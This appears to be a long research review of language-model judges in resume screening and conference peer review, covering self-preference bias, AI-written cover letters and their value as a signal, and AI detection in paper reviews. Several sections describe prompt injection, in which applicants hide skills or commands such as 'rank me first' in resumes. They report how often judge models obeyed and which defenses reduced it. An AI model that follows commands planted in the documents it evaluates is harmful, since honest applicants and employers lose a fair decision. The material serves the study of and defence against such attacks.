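Only DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries throughout. GPT-4o, which had the strongest bias against human summaries, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own in every version of the test. In the polishing test, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 both judged that LLaMA 3.3 had done the better job. Comparing the models' choices with those of human raters does little to clarify the pattern, since by that measure only LLaMA 3.3 showed a significant self-preference, of about 13% against GPT-4o.

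An applicant who tries to match the employer's model is therefore gambling. On these figures, using a capable model mattered far more than whether it was the one the employer used.

### Self-recognition and familiar wording

Xu and colleagues suggest that models favor their own text because of self-recognition, meaning that they detect and reward signs that they wrote it. They cite Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that models could tell their own output from other text to some degree, and that the models that did this better also showed more self-preference. The judges in the resume experiment were never asked to identify their own summaries, so its support for self-recognition is indirect. Larger models had more bias in the experiment, and larger models recognize themselves better in other studies. But larger models may also write better summaries or be more sensitive to style.

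A model may also favor its own writing without recognizing it as its own. Language models work by predicting text, so researchers can measure how predictable a passage is to a given model. A model's own phrasing will usually be predictable to it, and it may rate predictable text more highly.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this. Models from four openly available families answered 194 general prompts and judged each other's answers, but never their own. Judges still gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answers. Answers from their own family were also about twice as predictable to them, piece by piece, as answers from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the extra support by 61% but did not eliminate it. This is a correlation, so something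 else that goes along with predictability could be the real cause.

Small changes in wording and format can alter a decision even when authorship plays no part. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote several versions of each candidate's resume with the same facts. Six small open models scored each version separately. Changing the presentation reversed 28.5% to 45.6% of the decisions about which of two candidates was better, depending on the model. For one model, AI polish altered 40% of decisions, but scrambled layout altered 47%, an effect that can't plausibly come from the model recognizing its own writing. Some of the paired candidates were equally qualified, so many of these reversals would not have been unfair.

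### An instruction and a vote

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies for the bias against human summaries. For the simpler one, they instructed the judge to focus on content and not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the text. For the other, they took a majority vote among the judge and two much smaller models, LLaMA 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little or no self-preference.

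| Judge model | Bias before | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% (down 26%) | 30% (down 63%) |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% (down 62%) | 23% (down 71%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% (down 17%) | 29% (down 60%) |

The paper's introduction gives the overall reduction as 17% to 63%, but the paper's results go up to 71%. These reductions are relative, and even at the best result, 23%, the judge's side still won about 61% of the pairs.

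The instruction takes almost no effort to add, and it worked well for LLaMA 3.3. But it tells the judge to ignore the difference between human and AI writing, not the difference between its own writing and another model's, so its success doesn't show that self-recognition was the cause.

The vote is harder to assess, because adding random votes would also reduce the bias. If both small models voted by coin flip, the large model's choice would still win three times out of four, and its bias would fall by half, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o. The reported reductions are larger, so the small models did more than add noise. But they may be poor judges of candidates. In Chen and Xiao's tests, LLaMA 3.2 3B gave the better-qualified candidate the higher score in only 55% of pairs. An employer who adopted the vote might treat human writers more fairly but choose worse candidates. Xu and colleagues didn't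 measure whether the panel still picked the stronger applicant.

### The dispute over measurement

In 2026, several teams argued that the usual tests exaggerate self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a judge model voted for its own answer even though that answer was wrong or worse than a rival's. Earlier studies had counted such votes as bias, but a model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, and may be guessing.

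To separate the two, the team replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge again. Self-preference is then only the excess:

Δs = s(own wrong answer) − s(other model's wrong answer)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the same, better rival. For example, a judge might vote for its own wrong answers 48% of the time and for another model's wrong answers 43% of the time. An older test would give a result of 48%, while this one would give the difference, 5 percentage points.

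Over 37,448 comparisons, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, but the amount left varied widely. For LLaMA 3.3, one of the judges in the resume experiment, measured self-preference fell from 65% to 23% on a general-knowledge test and from 21% to slightly below zero on math problems. Summarizing news articles was perhaps the task closest to writing resume summaries. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries a little under half the time, but it voted for other models' inferior summaries about 20 percentage points more often.

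Guessing can't explain why a judge picks its own summary 91% of the time, because guessing pulls choices toward an even split, which Xu and colleagues' formula already scores as zero. The objection does expose a missing comparison, though, since no judge in the resume experiment had to choose between a human's summary and a different model's. If GPT-4o also picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries over human ones 91% of the time, its bias would be a preference for AI writing rather than for its own. That seems quite likely, given that GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

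Differences in writing skill also distort measurements of self-preference when models compete with each other. A model that writes well looks biased as a judge because its own text is better, while a model that writes poorly looks neutral. Awuni and colleagues correct for this by keeping the text fixed and changing the judge. Under the usual method, the Qwen family seemed to favor itself by 16 points and the Yi family not at all. With the text fixed, the estimate was 7.6 points for both.

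The same swap of judges can be applied to the adjusted resume figures for new summaries. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own summary over GPT-4o's about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summary slightly more often, about 59% of the time. In the other two pairings, a summary did about 1 and 9 percentage points better when its own model was the judge. On this rough calculation, a model's preference for its own summaries over another model's is small in the resume experiment and not always present.

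Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested self-preference without differences in wording. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same 200 prewritten sentences, then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing who had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher scores on average, but some models had chosen sets that nearly every judge liked. The team adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between the sets, giving at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion to two neighboring scores. After these steps, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). The team also found large differences between judges, and an average near zero can include some that favor their own sets and others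 that do the reverse.

The effect came back when the team added labels. Judges scored a set about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. Labels can't explain the resume result, since those judges saw none. A preference for familiar wording is a more plausible cause there. The experiment couldn't detect that preference because the sets contained no model-written prose, so the blind result doesn't overturn the resume result.

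The strongest recent evidence of self-preference comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The main measure is the average rank an answer got from the seven other models minus the rank it got from the model that wrote it, so the quality of the answer cancels out. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average and by nearly three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

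The study also shows that a simple win rate can mislead. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99% of the competition, but the judges as a group also ranked its answers first. The smaller Qwen model placed its own answers above only 19% of the competition, yet ranked them higher than the other judges did. The raw bias in the resume experiment is a win rate of this kind.

When Ansari and colleagues named the model behind each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. This seems to conflict with the label experiment, but a model's name carries a reputation, and a judge may not recognize the name as its own. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet say which rankings were more accurate. The medical answers also differed in substance, so a judge may favor its own answer because it would recommend the same treatment. This is less likely with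 a resume that a model has only polished.

### Cover letters and newer models

The closest repeat of the resume experiment with newer models uses cover letters. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairings of a CV with a job, drawing on the same public collection of resumes. Eleven models wrote a letter for each pairing. Nine of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The paper wrongly describes the 67% to 82% from the resume experiment as the share of times a judge chose its own text.

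When the judges saw the CV along with the letter, self-preference was small and varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters. DeepSeek V4 Flash rated its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidate, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5-mini and 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The whole panel also rated some of these models' letters highly. Subtracting the panel's average preference for each writer leaves about 0.12 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

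The 82% bias in the resume experiment and the tenth-of-a-point bias in the cover-letter scores can both be correct because they measure different things. The resume experiment forced a choice between two descriptions of one person, so a slight but consistent preference could decide nearly every pair. The 82% shows how consistent the preference was, while the cover-letter scores show how large it was relative to everything else. On the CV alone, the stronger half of the candidates scored 2.25 points higher than the weaker half, about ten times the largest self-preference. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, also found that models usually choose the better-qualified candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs where qualifications differed. But models didn't reliably abstain when two candidates were equally qualified, and wording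 could decide the result in those cases.

Pagan and colleagues calculated what would happen if the 25 stronger candidates for a job all used one model to rewrite their resumes and the 25 weaker ones all used another. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates would lose their places because of the difference in models. Roughly two more would lose theirs even if everyone used the same model, partly because the judges' scores are noisy.

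Most of that harm comes from preferences the judges share, not from self-preference. Every judge scored letters higher when they closely matched the job advertisement, and measurable features of style explained the scores almost as well as the writer's identity did. Pagan and colleagues say applicants who can't pay for a better model are at a disadvantage, although many commercial chatbots have free versions.

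None of the letters came from a person, so the study can't show whether 2026 models still prefer AI writing to human writing. That preference was the largest effect in the resume experiment, whose newest models date from 2024. Neither study tracked actual hiring. Some evidence exists for human employers: Xu and colleagues cite Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), who found that algorithmic writing help on resumes led to more hires. If people also respond to polished writing, recruiters were already rewarding part of what the judge models reward.

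### How many employers let a model screen

Surveys show that many employers use AI in hiring, but their estimates of how many use it to screen applicants vary widely. In a 2026 Resume Genius poll of 1,000 US hiring managers, 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% said it screened or ranked applications (Bramwell, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). If the 35% is a share of only the companies that use AI, the share of all companies is about 28%.

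In a 2025 Resume.org poll described in HR Tech Feed's *Survey*, 57% of companies used AI in hiring, and 79% of those used it to review resumes, or 45% of all companies. The share appears to be much lower in a 2025 survey by SHRM, an association for human resources staff. According to the vendor Stealth Agents, 43% of organizations in that survey used AI in human resources, and 44% of those that used it for recruiting applied it to resume screening, which would be at most 19% of all organizations.

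The highest figures are for AI use in hiring decisions. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* describes a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US human resources employees, 73% of whom said they used AI in these decisions. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), which appears to cover the same survey, adds that 65% said AI automatically rejects some applicants before a person looks at them. The 65% figure is hard to reconcile with 35% or fewer using AI to screen, unless respondents counted simple rules, such as a required license, as AI.

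Several of these surveys come from companies that sell resume services, and none of the figures separates language models from older keyword filters. Castleman and colleagues mention a claim that roughly 90% of employers use AI to filter and rank candidates, but they call it alleged and note that business secrecy makes reliable statistics hard to get. They suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without adapting them to hiring. The resume and cover-letter experiments imitate this situation.

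Applicants usually can't find out which model will read their resumes, but employers can. An employer could take applications that predate AI writing tools, have several models polish them, including the one it uses for screening, and run every version through its screening software with the real job advertisement. It could then compare the results for the human version, its own model's version and the other models' versions, which is the comparison missing from the resume experiment. The test would also show how many shortlist places would go to different applicants.

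## Job applications written to influence screening software

Applicants have long worded their applications to please whoever reads them, and writer models have made this much easier. This can make an application less informative even when every statement in it is true and the judge model has no self-preference. The loss is clearest in cover letters, which employers valued partly because they took effort to write.

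### What a tailored letter used to show

Economists call an action a signal if people take it partly to reveal something others can't observe directly, such as ability. Michael Spence described the idea for job markets in 1973. A letter tailored to one job works as a signal when

cost to a strong applicant < benefit of sending it < cost to a weak applicant

Suppose a tailored letter is worth $4 to an applicant because it improves the chance of getting the job. A strong programmer understands what the job requires and can write the letter in $2 worth of time. A weak programmer would need $6 worth of time, so only the strong programmer writes one. If a language model cuts both costs to a few cents, both applicants send a letter, and the employer can't use it to tell them apart.

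Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this in *Making Talk Cheap* with data from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. According to Galdin in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

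Galdin and Silbert measured tailoring by having a language model answer nine questions about each proposal. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the details of the post, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker scored zero on the first five. They estimated effort from the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

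Before that release, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation (a typical difference between proposals) improved the worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by about $26. By mid-2024, it helped only as much as a cut of about $15. Higher scores also no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job with a five-star rating, although time spent on the application still did. Among proposals from the platform's own AI tool, those that workers spent more time on tended to have lower scores.

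Scores varied more after ChatGPT's release than before it, so this loss didn't come from proposals becoming more alike. Employers could still tell them apart, but the differences revealed less about the workers.

### Who gains and who loses

Comparing the two periods can't isolate the effect of letters, partly because the number of applications per job more than doubled. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT. They inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job from the worker's price and effort, then simulated the same market without informative letters.

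| Outcome | Change without informative letters |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | Down 19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | Up 14% |
| Average wages | Down 5% |
| Hires per posted job | Down 1.5% |
| Workers' total benefit | Down 4% |
| Employers' total benefit | Up less than 1% |

Without letters, employers in the model rely more on price, and able workers tend to charge more because their costs are higher. Able workers with high costs lose the most, and their hiring falls by 24%. A worker's reputation on the site and other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they can't replace the letter. Employers get weaker workers but pay them less, which leaves employers about as well off as before.

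These figures are for a case in which letters lose all their information, whereas real letters kept more than half of their value to employers ($15 of $26). They also depend on the model's estimate of ability, which nobody measured directly.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the effects of an AI writing tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the paper compares them with everyone else. Using the tool increased the tailoring of cover letters by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had tailored their letters least gained the most. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score and hearing back rose by 22%. That shift favors established workers over newcomers, who have no work history to show.

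Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. This is some evidence against large immediate harm, but their data cover only about five months after the launch, when letters still carried some information. The totals also don't show whether employers were choosing less able people.

Two other projects point to a moderate loss of information. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, Bo Cowgill and colleagues found that generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

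### Tailoring, exaggeration and hidden text

The employers on Freelancer.com were people, and the site's ranking software did not use the proposals. When software scores the text, an applicant with access to a similar scoring tool can test one version after another. *SYNAPSE* (Erol, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. A writer model produces several versions of a resume. The system scores each version against job advertisements, then combines and rewrites the best ones over five rounds. Across 100 resumes, the match score rose by a median of 62%.

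The system carries the best versions into the next round unchanged, so the top score can't fall. The system also does the scoring, and the team didn't test whether employers preferred the new resumes or whether the resumes were still true. The result shows how much rewriting can raise the score, but it doesn't show how many more interviews applicants would get.

Attempts to influence screening software differ in what they change and in how an employer could detect them.

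| Tactic | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest tailoring | Moving a relevant skill to the top | Nothing, because the claim is true |
| Exaggeration | Turning a short course into "expertise" | A skills test or a call to a former employer |
| Hidden content | A list of skills that only software can read | Comparing the visible page with the text the software extracts |
| Hidden command | A sentence telling the software to rank the applicant first | The same comparison, or a search for instructions |

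Honest tailoring can already change decisions, given how often presentation alone reversed them in Chen and Xiao's tests. Employers can't fairly punish applicants for this, since choosing which true facts to emphasize is part of writing a resume.

An application can contain exaggerations the applicant didn't intend. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) describes tools that rewrite a resume, generate interview questions from it and give feedback on the answers. If the first step adds an invented certification, the later steps treat it as fact. The researchers had removed names from their test resumes for privacy, and the fully automated version made up identity details in 6 of 60 outputs. An applicant would probably notice a wrong name, but might overlook an invented certification or decide to keep it.

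### Hidden text in real resumes

Prompt injection is possible because a judge model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's resume as text in the same prompt. If the resume contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Applicants who add such text usually hide it from human readers. Some researchers have done the same in manuscripts to influence AI-assisted peer review.

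*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company. Some came from its applicant-matching product and others from employers' applicant tracking systems. The main detector first looked for text that a person would be unlikely to see. A language model then judged whether the text was a deliberate attempt to influence screening or a formatting accident.

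The detector flagged 2,030 resumes, or about 1%. More than 90% of these hid content, most often skills, but no commands. The reported percentages for the two groups of resumes imply that about 140 contained hidden commands, or roughly one in 1,400.

In the tracking systems, the share of flagged resumes stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. According to the paper's abstract, prevalence has increased over the past one to two years, but the latest figure is back within the earlier range. The number of flagged resumes in the matching product still grew, because total applications grew faster than the share fell.

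Manual checks suggest that the true share of resumes with hidden text could be slightly lower than the flagged share, although Zhang and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. In a subset of about 62,000 resumes, the main detector had an estimated 110 false alarms, often decorative text, and 41 known misses. The true share could also be higher. Reviewers found no hidden text in 100 resumes that both of the team's detectors had passed, but a sample of that size can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of the rest.

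The study counts attempts to influence screening software but not how many succeeded, because the resumes came without hiring decisions. Some attempts were not aimed at language models, since hidden keywords also target older keyword filters and appeared in resumes from 2019, before screening with language models was common. hireEZ uses both detectors in its product, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is real and that its detectors work.

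Hidden keywords may not help much against a language model. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, added different kinds of hidden text to candidate profiles and counted how often a judge model raised its rating. Keywords were the least effective kind for most models. With GPT-4o mini, they raised 6.6% of ratings, while invented work experience raised 40%. Vulnerability could also vary widely between settings of the same model. GPT-5 mini raised its rating about 95% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting and about 20% on its highest.

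Mu and colleagues also asked three people with hiring experience to judge whether the candidate matched the job in 61 pairings. All three agreed in only 25 cases, and in 19 of those they rejected the candidate. Adding hidden text raised the share of these clear rejections that the models rated as at least a potential match from 5.3% to 42.2%. Nineteen cases is a small sample, but disagreement over borderline candidates can't explain an increase this large.

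### One injected resume among ten

Baxi, Xu and colleagues tested how the benefit changes as more applicants use the same trick. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), they gave two judge models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, ten invented resumes for one IT support job. The models ranked the resumes from 1 to 10, with and without a sentence added to one of them. The sentence added no qualifications. It either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate first.

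In one test, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In another, five had ten years and five had five years.

| Judge and added sentence | Places gained among equals | Places gained by a stronger candidate | Places gained by a weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | 4.16 | 1.46 | 3.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, command | 4.09 | 1.96 | 6.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini, praise | 0.64 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
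| GPT-4o-mini, command | 2.36 | 1.03 | 2.64 |

Among ten equal candidates, the average starting place is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the praise and the command each produced gains close to that limit. Praise rarely changed GPT-4o-mini's ranking, but the command often did. GPT-4o-mini's reported average gain of 0.64 places for praise is hard to reconcile with the report that the resume rose in only 7.4% of rounds. To average 0.64, the resume would have had to jump more than eight places nearly every time it rose.

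The sentence can lift a weaker candidate above a stronger one if it adds more to the judge's score than the difference in experience does. Suppose a judge gives one point per year of experience, so the stronger candidates score 10 and the weaker ones 5. If the sentence adds 3 points, a weaker candidate who includes it scores 8 and still ranks below the stronger ones, but if it adds 6, that candidate scores 11 and ranks above all five of them.

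Weaker candidates also have more room to rise. If the judge first ranks everyone by experience, the weaker candidates start in eighth place on average. A gain of 6.5 places would then put one of them ahead of most or all of the stronger candidates. This was probably the usual outcome with DeepSeek-V3.2 and the command, although Baxi and colleagues describe such reversals as occasional.

### Why the gain disappears

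When more applicants added the sentence, each of them gained less, and the gain approached zero when most did so. Part of the reason is arithmetic, because ten people can't all move up in a ranking of ten. In the extreme case where every resume with the sentence ranks above every resume without it, and *k* of ten equal candidates use it, the average gain is

gain = (10 − *k*)/2

One user gains 4.5 places, five users gain 2.5 each, eight gain 1 each, and ten gain nothing.

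With DeepSeek-V3.2, the benefit faded faster than in the extreme case. When eight of the ten resumes had the sentence, a resume with it rose in almost no rounds, whereas in the extreme case it would still have risen in more than half. The model probably also gave the sentence less weight when most of the resumes had it.

In a full ranking, the places some applicants gain equal the places others lose, so a small gain for most applicants can mean a larger loss for the rest. If eight of ten applicants add the sentence and gain half a place on average, the two who leave it out lose an average of two places. The study didn't measure this harm, so the shrinking gains it found don't show that widespread injection is harmless.

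If a real applicant pool contains any injection, it would usually contain very little, and injection worked best in the experiment when it was rare. If 1% of applicants hide text in their resumes, independently of one another, a pool of 50 has about a 39% chance of containing at least one such resume and a 9% chance of containing two or more. But most real hidden text lists skills, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also used only one job and two models that are no longer current.

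### How well defenses work

The simplest defense is to tell the judge model to reject any applicant who tries to cheat. Mu and colleagues tested this defense, additional training to help the model recognize instructions inserted into the text it is judging, and the two combined.

| Defense | Reduction in successful attacks | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.2% |
| Instruction | 10.1 percentage points | 33.7% |
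| Additional training | 15.4 percentage points | 35.9% |
| Both | 26.3 percentage points | 26.8% |

The combined defense stopped the most attacks but would do more harm than good for most employers. If 10 of 1,000 applicants used hidden text, it would prevent fewer than three successful attempts and reject about 190 more honest applicants. This estimate is rough because it combines the resume measurement with a separate experiment, but the imbalance is very large.

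Separating the resume from the employer's instructions seems more promising. The software marks where the resume begins and ends, and the instructions tell the model to treat everything inside as evidence, never as a command. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested this on 104 invented documents. Filters that removed suspicious text still let 16.7% of attacks succeed, while separation stopped them all. However, the test used a simulated judge that looked for commands only outside the marked section, so it couldn't obey anything inside. The perfect result follows from that design and is weak evidence of how a real language model would behave.

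*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) provides better evidence from four real models and 210 resumes. Without protection, the models followed about 96% of the requests embedded in resumes. Setting explicit rules about who could change a decision and separating the resume text cut this to below 6%. Some attacks left the decision unchanged but made the model's stated reasons inconsistent with it. A recruiter who relied on those reasons could be misled even when the defense had protected the decision.

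Separation does little about hidden skills, because the judge is supposed to use skills as evidence. A better check is to compare what a person sees on the page with what the software extracts. Zhang and colleagues' second detector did this, and an estimated 93% of the resumes it flagged contained deliberately hidden text. General-purpose detectors did much worse on hireEZ's resumes. Two found only 5–7% of the hidden text, and a third found 87%, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags were correct. The comparison favored hireEZ's detectors, though, because the test included only hidden text that both of them had already found.

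An applicant can avoid all these checks by putting a false claim in the visible text. Barach excludes such claims from the benchmark, treating them as a problem of truthfulness rather than injection. To catch them, an employer needs evidence from outside the application, such as a reference, a work sample or a supervised test. Galdin and Silbert suggest more short trial contracts, which let employers judge the work itself. Trials would also let newcomers show their ability without a long work history, but they cost far more per applicant than reading a letter.

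## AI-assisted papers and AI-assisted peer review

Some machine learning conferences publish papers together with their reviews, scores and decisions, whereas researchers studying hiring rarely see what happened to real applications. AI now helps write both the papers and the reviews, so researchers can use these records to study how reviewers, with and without AI help, judge papers written with and without it.

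### How a conference reviews a paper

In computer science, conferences publish full papers and can carry as much prestige as journals. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are three of the largest in machine learning. Authors submit papers anonymously, and three or four researchers usually review each one. Each reviewer describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses and scores it, on a scale from 1 to 10 at ICLR. The authors reply, and reviewers may then change their scores. An area chair weighs the reviews and writes a metareview that recommends acceptance or rejection. More senior organizers make the final decision.

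Peer review is noisy even without AI. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues recount in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) that NeurIPS once had two committees judge the same papers, and that each would have rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted. Reviewers are also overloaded. Kim, Deng and colleagues report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) that ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023, and required qualified authors to review other people's papers.

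### How much of the text comes from AI

Estimates of AI use depend on the detector. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) models a document's word frequencies as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where P and Q are the word frequencies of human and AI writing, and finds the AI share α that best fits the text. It classifies a document as AI-assisted if α is above 15%. The AI samples used to estimate Q came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the method may miss text from other models.

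The commercial detector Pangram splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags those that probably contain AI text. NeurIPS (2026) used it on submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The company that makes Pangram analyzed ICLR's 2026 papers and reviews.

| Material | What the detector counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 papers (Sharma and colleagues) | α above 15% | 3.3% |
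| ICLR 2025 reviews (Sharma and colleagues) | α above 15% | 26.7% |
| ICLR 2026 papers (Pangram) | More than half AI content | 9% |
| ICLR 2026 reviews (Pangram) | Fully AI-generated | 21% |
| NeurIPS 2026 position papers (NeurIPS) | At least half of windows flagged | 70.5% |
| NeurIPS 2026 dataset and evaluation papers (NeurIPS) | At least half of windows flagged | 43.7% |
| ICML 2026 reviews, AI prohibited (Kim and colleagues) | AI-generated or mixed | 48% |
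| ICML 2026 reviews, limited AI use allowed (Kim and colleagues) | AI-generated or mixed | 63% |

A year earlier, the two NeurIPS figures were 28.5% and 5.6%, so AI writing in papers is rising quickly.

Pangram rarely mistakes purely human text for AI text. NeurIPS cites audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, and none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, had half of its windows flagged. Mixed text is harder to measure, because one AI-written paragraph can cause a whole window to be flagged. When the organizers cut the windows to about 100 words, the share of position papers with at least 90% of windows flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. But the shorter windows also missed more AI text, and only seven of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT reached the 90% mark.

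Detectors may also mistake human reviews that a model has polished for AI-written ones. Pangram did not flag human-written samples that GPT-5.5 had only proofread or copyedited, but the organizers tested only ten passages. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labeled human reviews as AI-written after a model had polished them. Some of the flagged ICML reviewers may therefore have formed their own opinions and asked a model to improve the English.

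Reviewers' own answers confirm that language model use is common. In an anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of reviewers under the no-AI policy said they had used one anyway. The survey excluded reviewers whom the organizers had already caught.

### Model reviewers and simulated papers

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference in which models wrote some of the papers and all of the reviews. They took 100 real ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics, and had two DeepSeek models write a matching paper from each one's keywords. The models searched the literature, chose an idea, planned experiments and predicted the results without running the experiments. To keep very large predicted gains from giving the model-written papers an advantage, the team capped each predicted improvement at the size of the improvement in the matching human paper.

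A review system then simulated peer review, including three reviewers, a rebuttal and a metareview. It accepted papers with an average score of at least 6. The current version of the study uses GPT-5.5 as the main reviewer and repeats the test with two other models.

| Reviewer model | Average score, human papers | Average score, model-written papers | Human papers accepted | Model-written papers accepted |
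|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

Self-preference doesn't seem to be the main cause, since GPT-5.5 favored the DeepSeek-written papers more than DeepSeek's own newer model did.

The team then took the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest lead, about 0.8 points on average, and asked people with graduate training in computer science to compare them. Two people judged each pair without knowing who had written what. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgments and the model's in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

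Of the 30 judgments behind those percentages, 17 favored the human papers, 10 favored the model-written ones and 3 were ties. If the annotators had no preference, a lead at least that large in either direction would occur about a quarter of the time. So the check is weak evidence that people prefer the human papers, but much better evidence that they don't share the reviewer model's preference, since that model favored the model-written paper in all 15 pairs. The choice of pairs also exaggerates the disagreement, because scores contain random error and the pairs with the largest gaps are likely to be those in which error helped the model-written paper. A random sample of pairs would have given a fairer comparison.

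The reviewer models accepted more than half of a set of papers whose experimental results nobody had measured. A judge model that sees only the manuscript can check whether the numbers are plausible, but not whether anyone ran the experiment.

*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) reports that some papers submitted to ICLR 2027 still contained instructions to replace their results with real ones. One states that all its values are "simulated placeholder results." Without that sentence, reviewers would have seen a normal-looking table. Shah cautions that such statements don't establish that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. They do suggest that some authors submitted papers without reading them closely.

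### Why AI-assisted reviews looked kinder to AI-assisted papers

Sharma, Joachims and Dean, at Cornell University, studied more than 125,000 real paper-review pairs. They focused mainly on ICLR in 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also publishes the reviews of rejected papers. The average scores at first suggest favoritism.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
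| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave all papers higher scores than other reviews did, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers than for human-written ones. Adjusting for research area barely changed this difference.

An invented example shows how this pattern can arise without favoritism. Suppose human and AI-assisted reviewers both give every strong paper a 7, but human reviewers give weak papers a 3 while AI-assisted reviewers give them a 4. Neither group considers whether AI helped write a paper. Suppose also that 25 of 100 human-written papers are weak, compared with 60 of 100 AI-assisted papers.

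| Invented scores | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strong paper | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Any weak paper | 3 | 4 | +1 |
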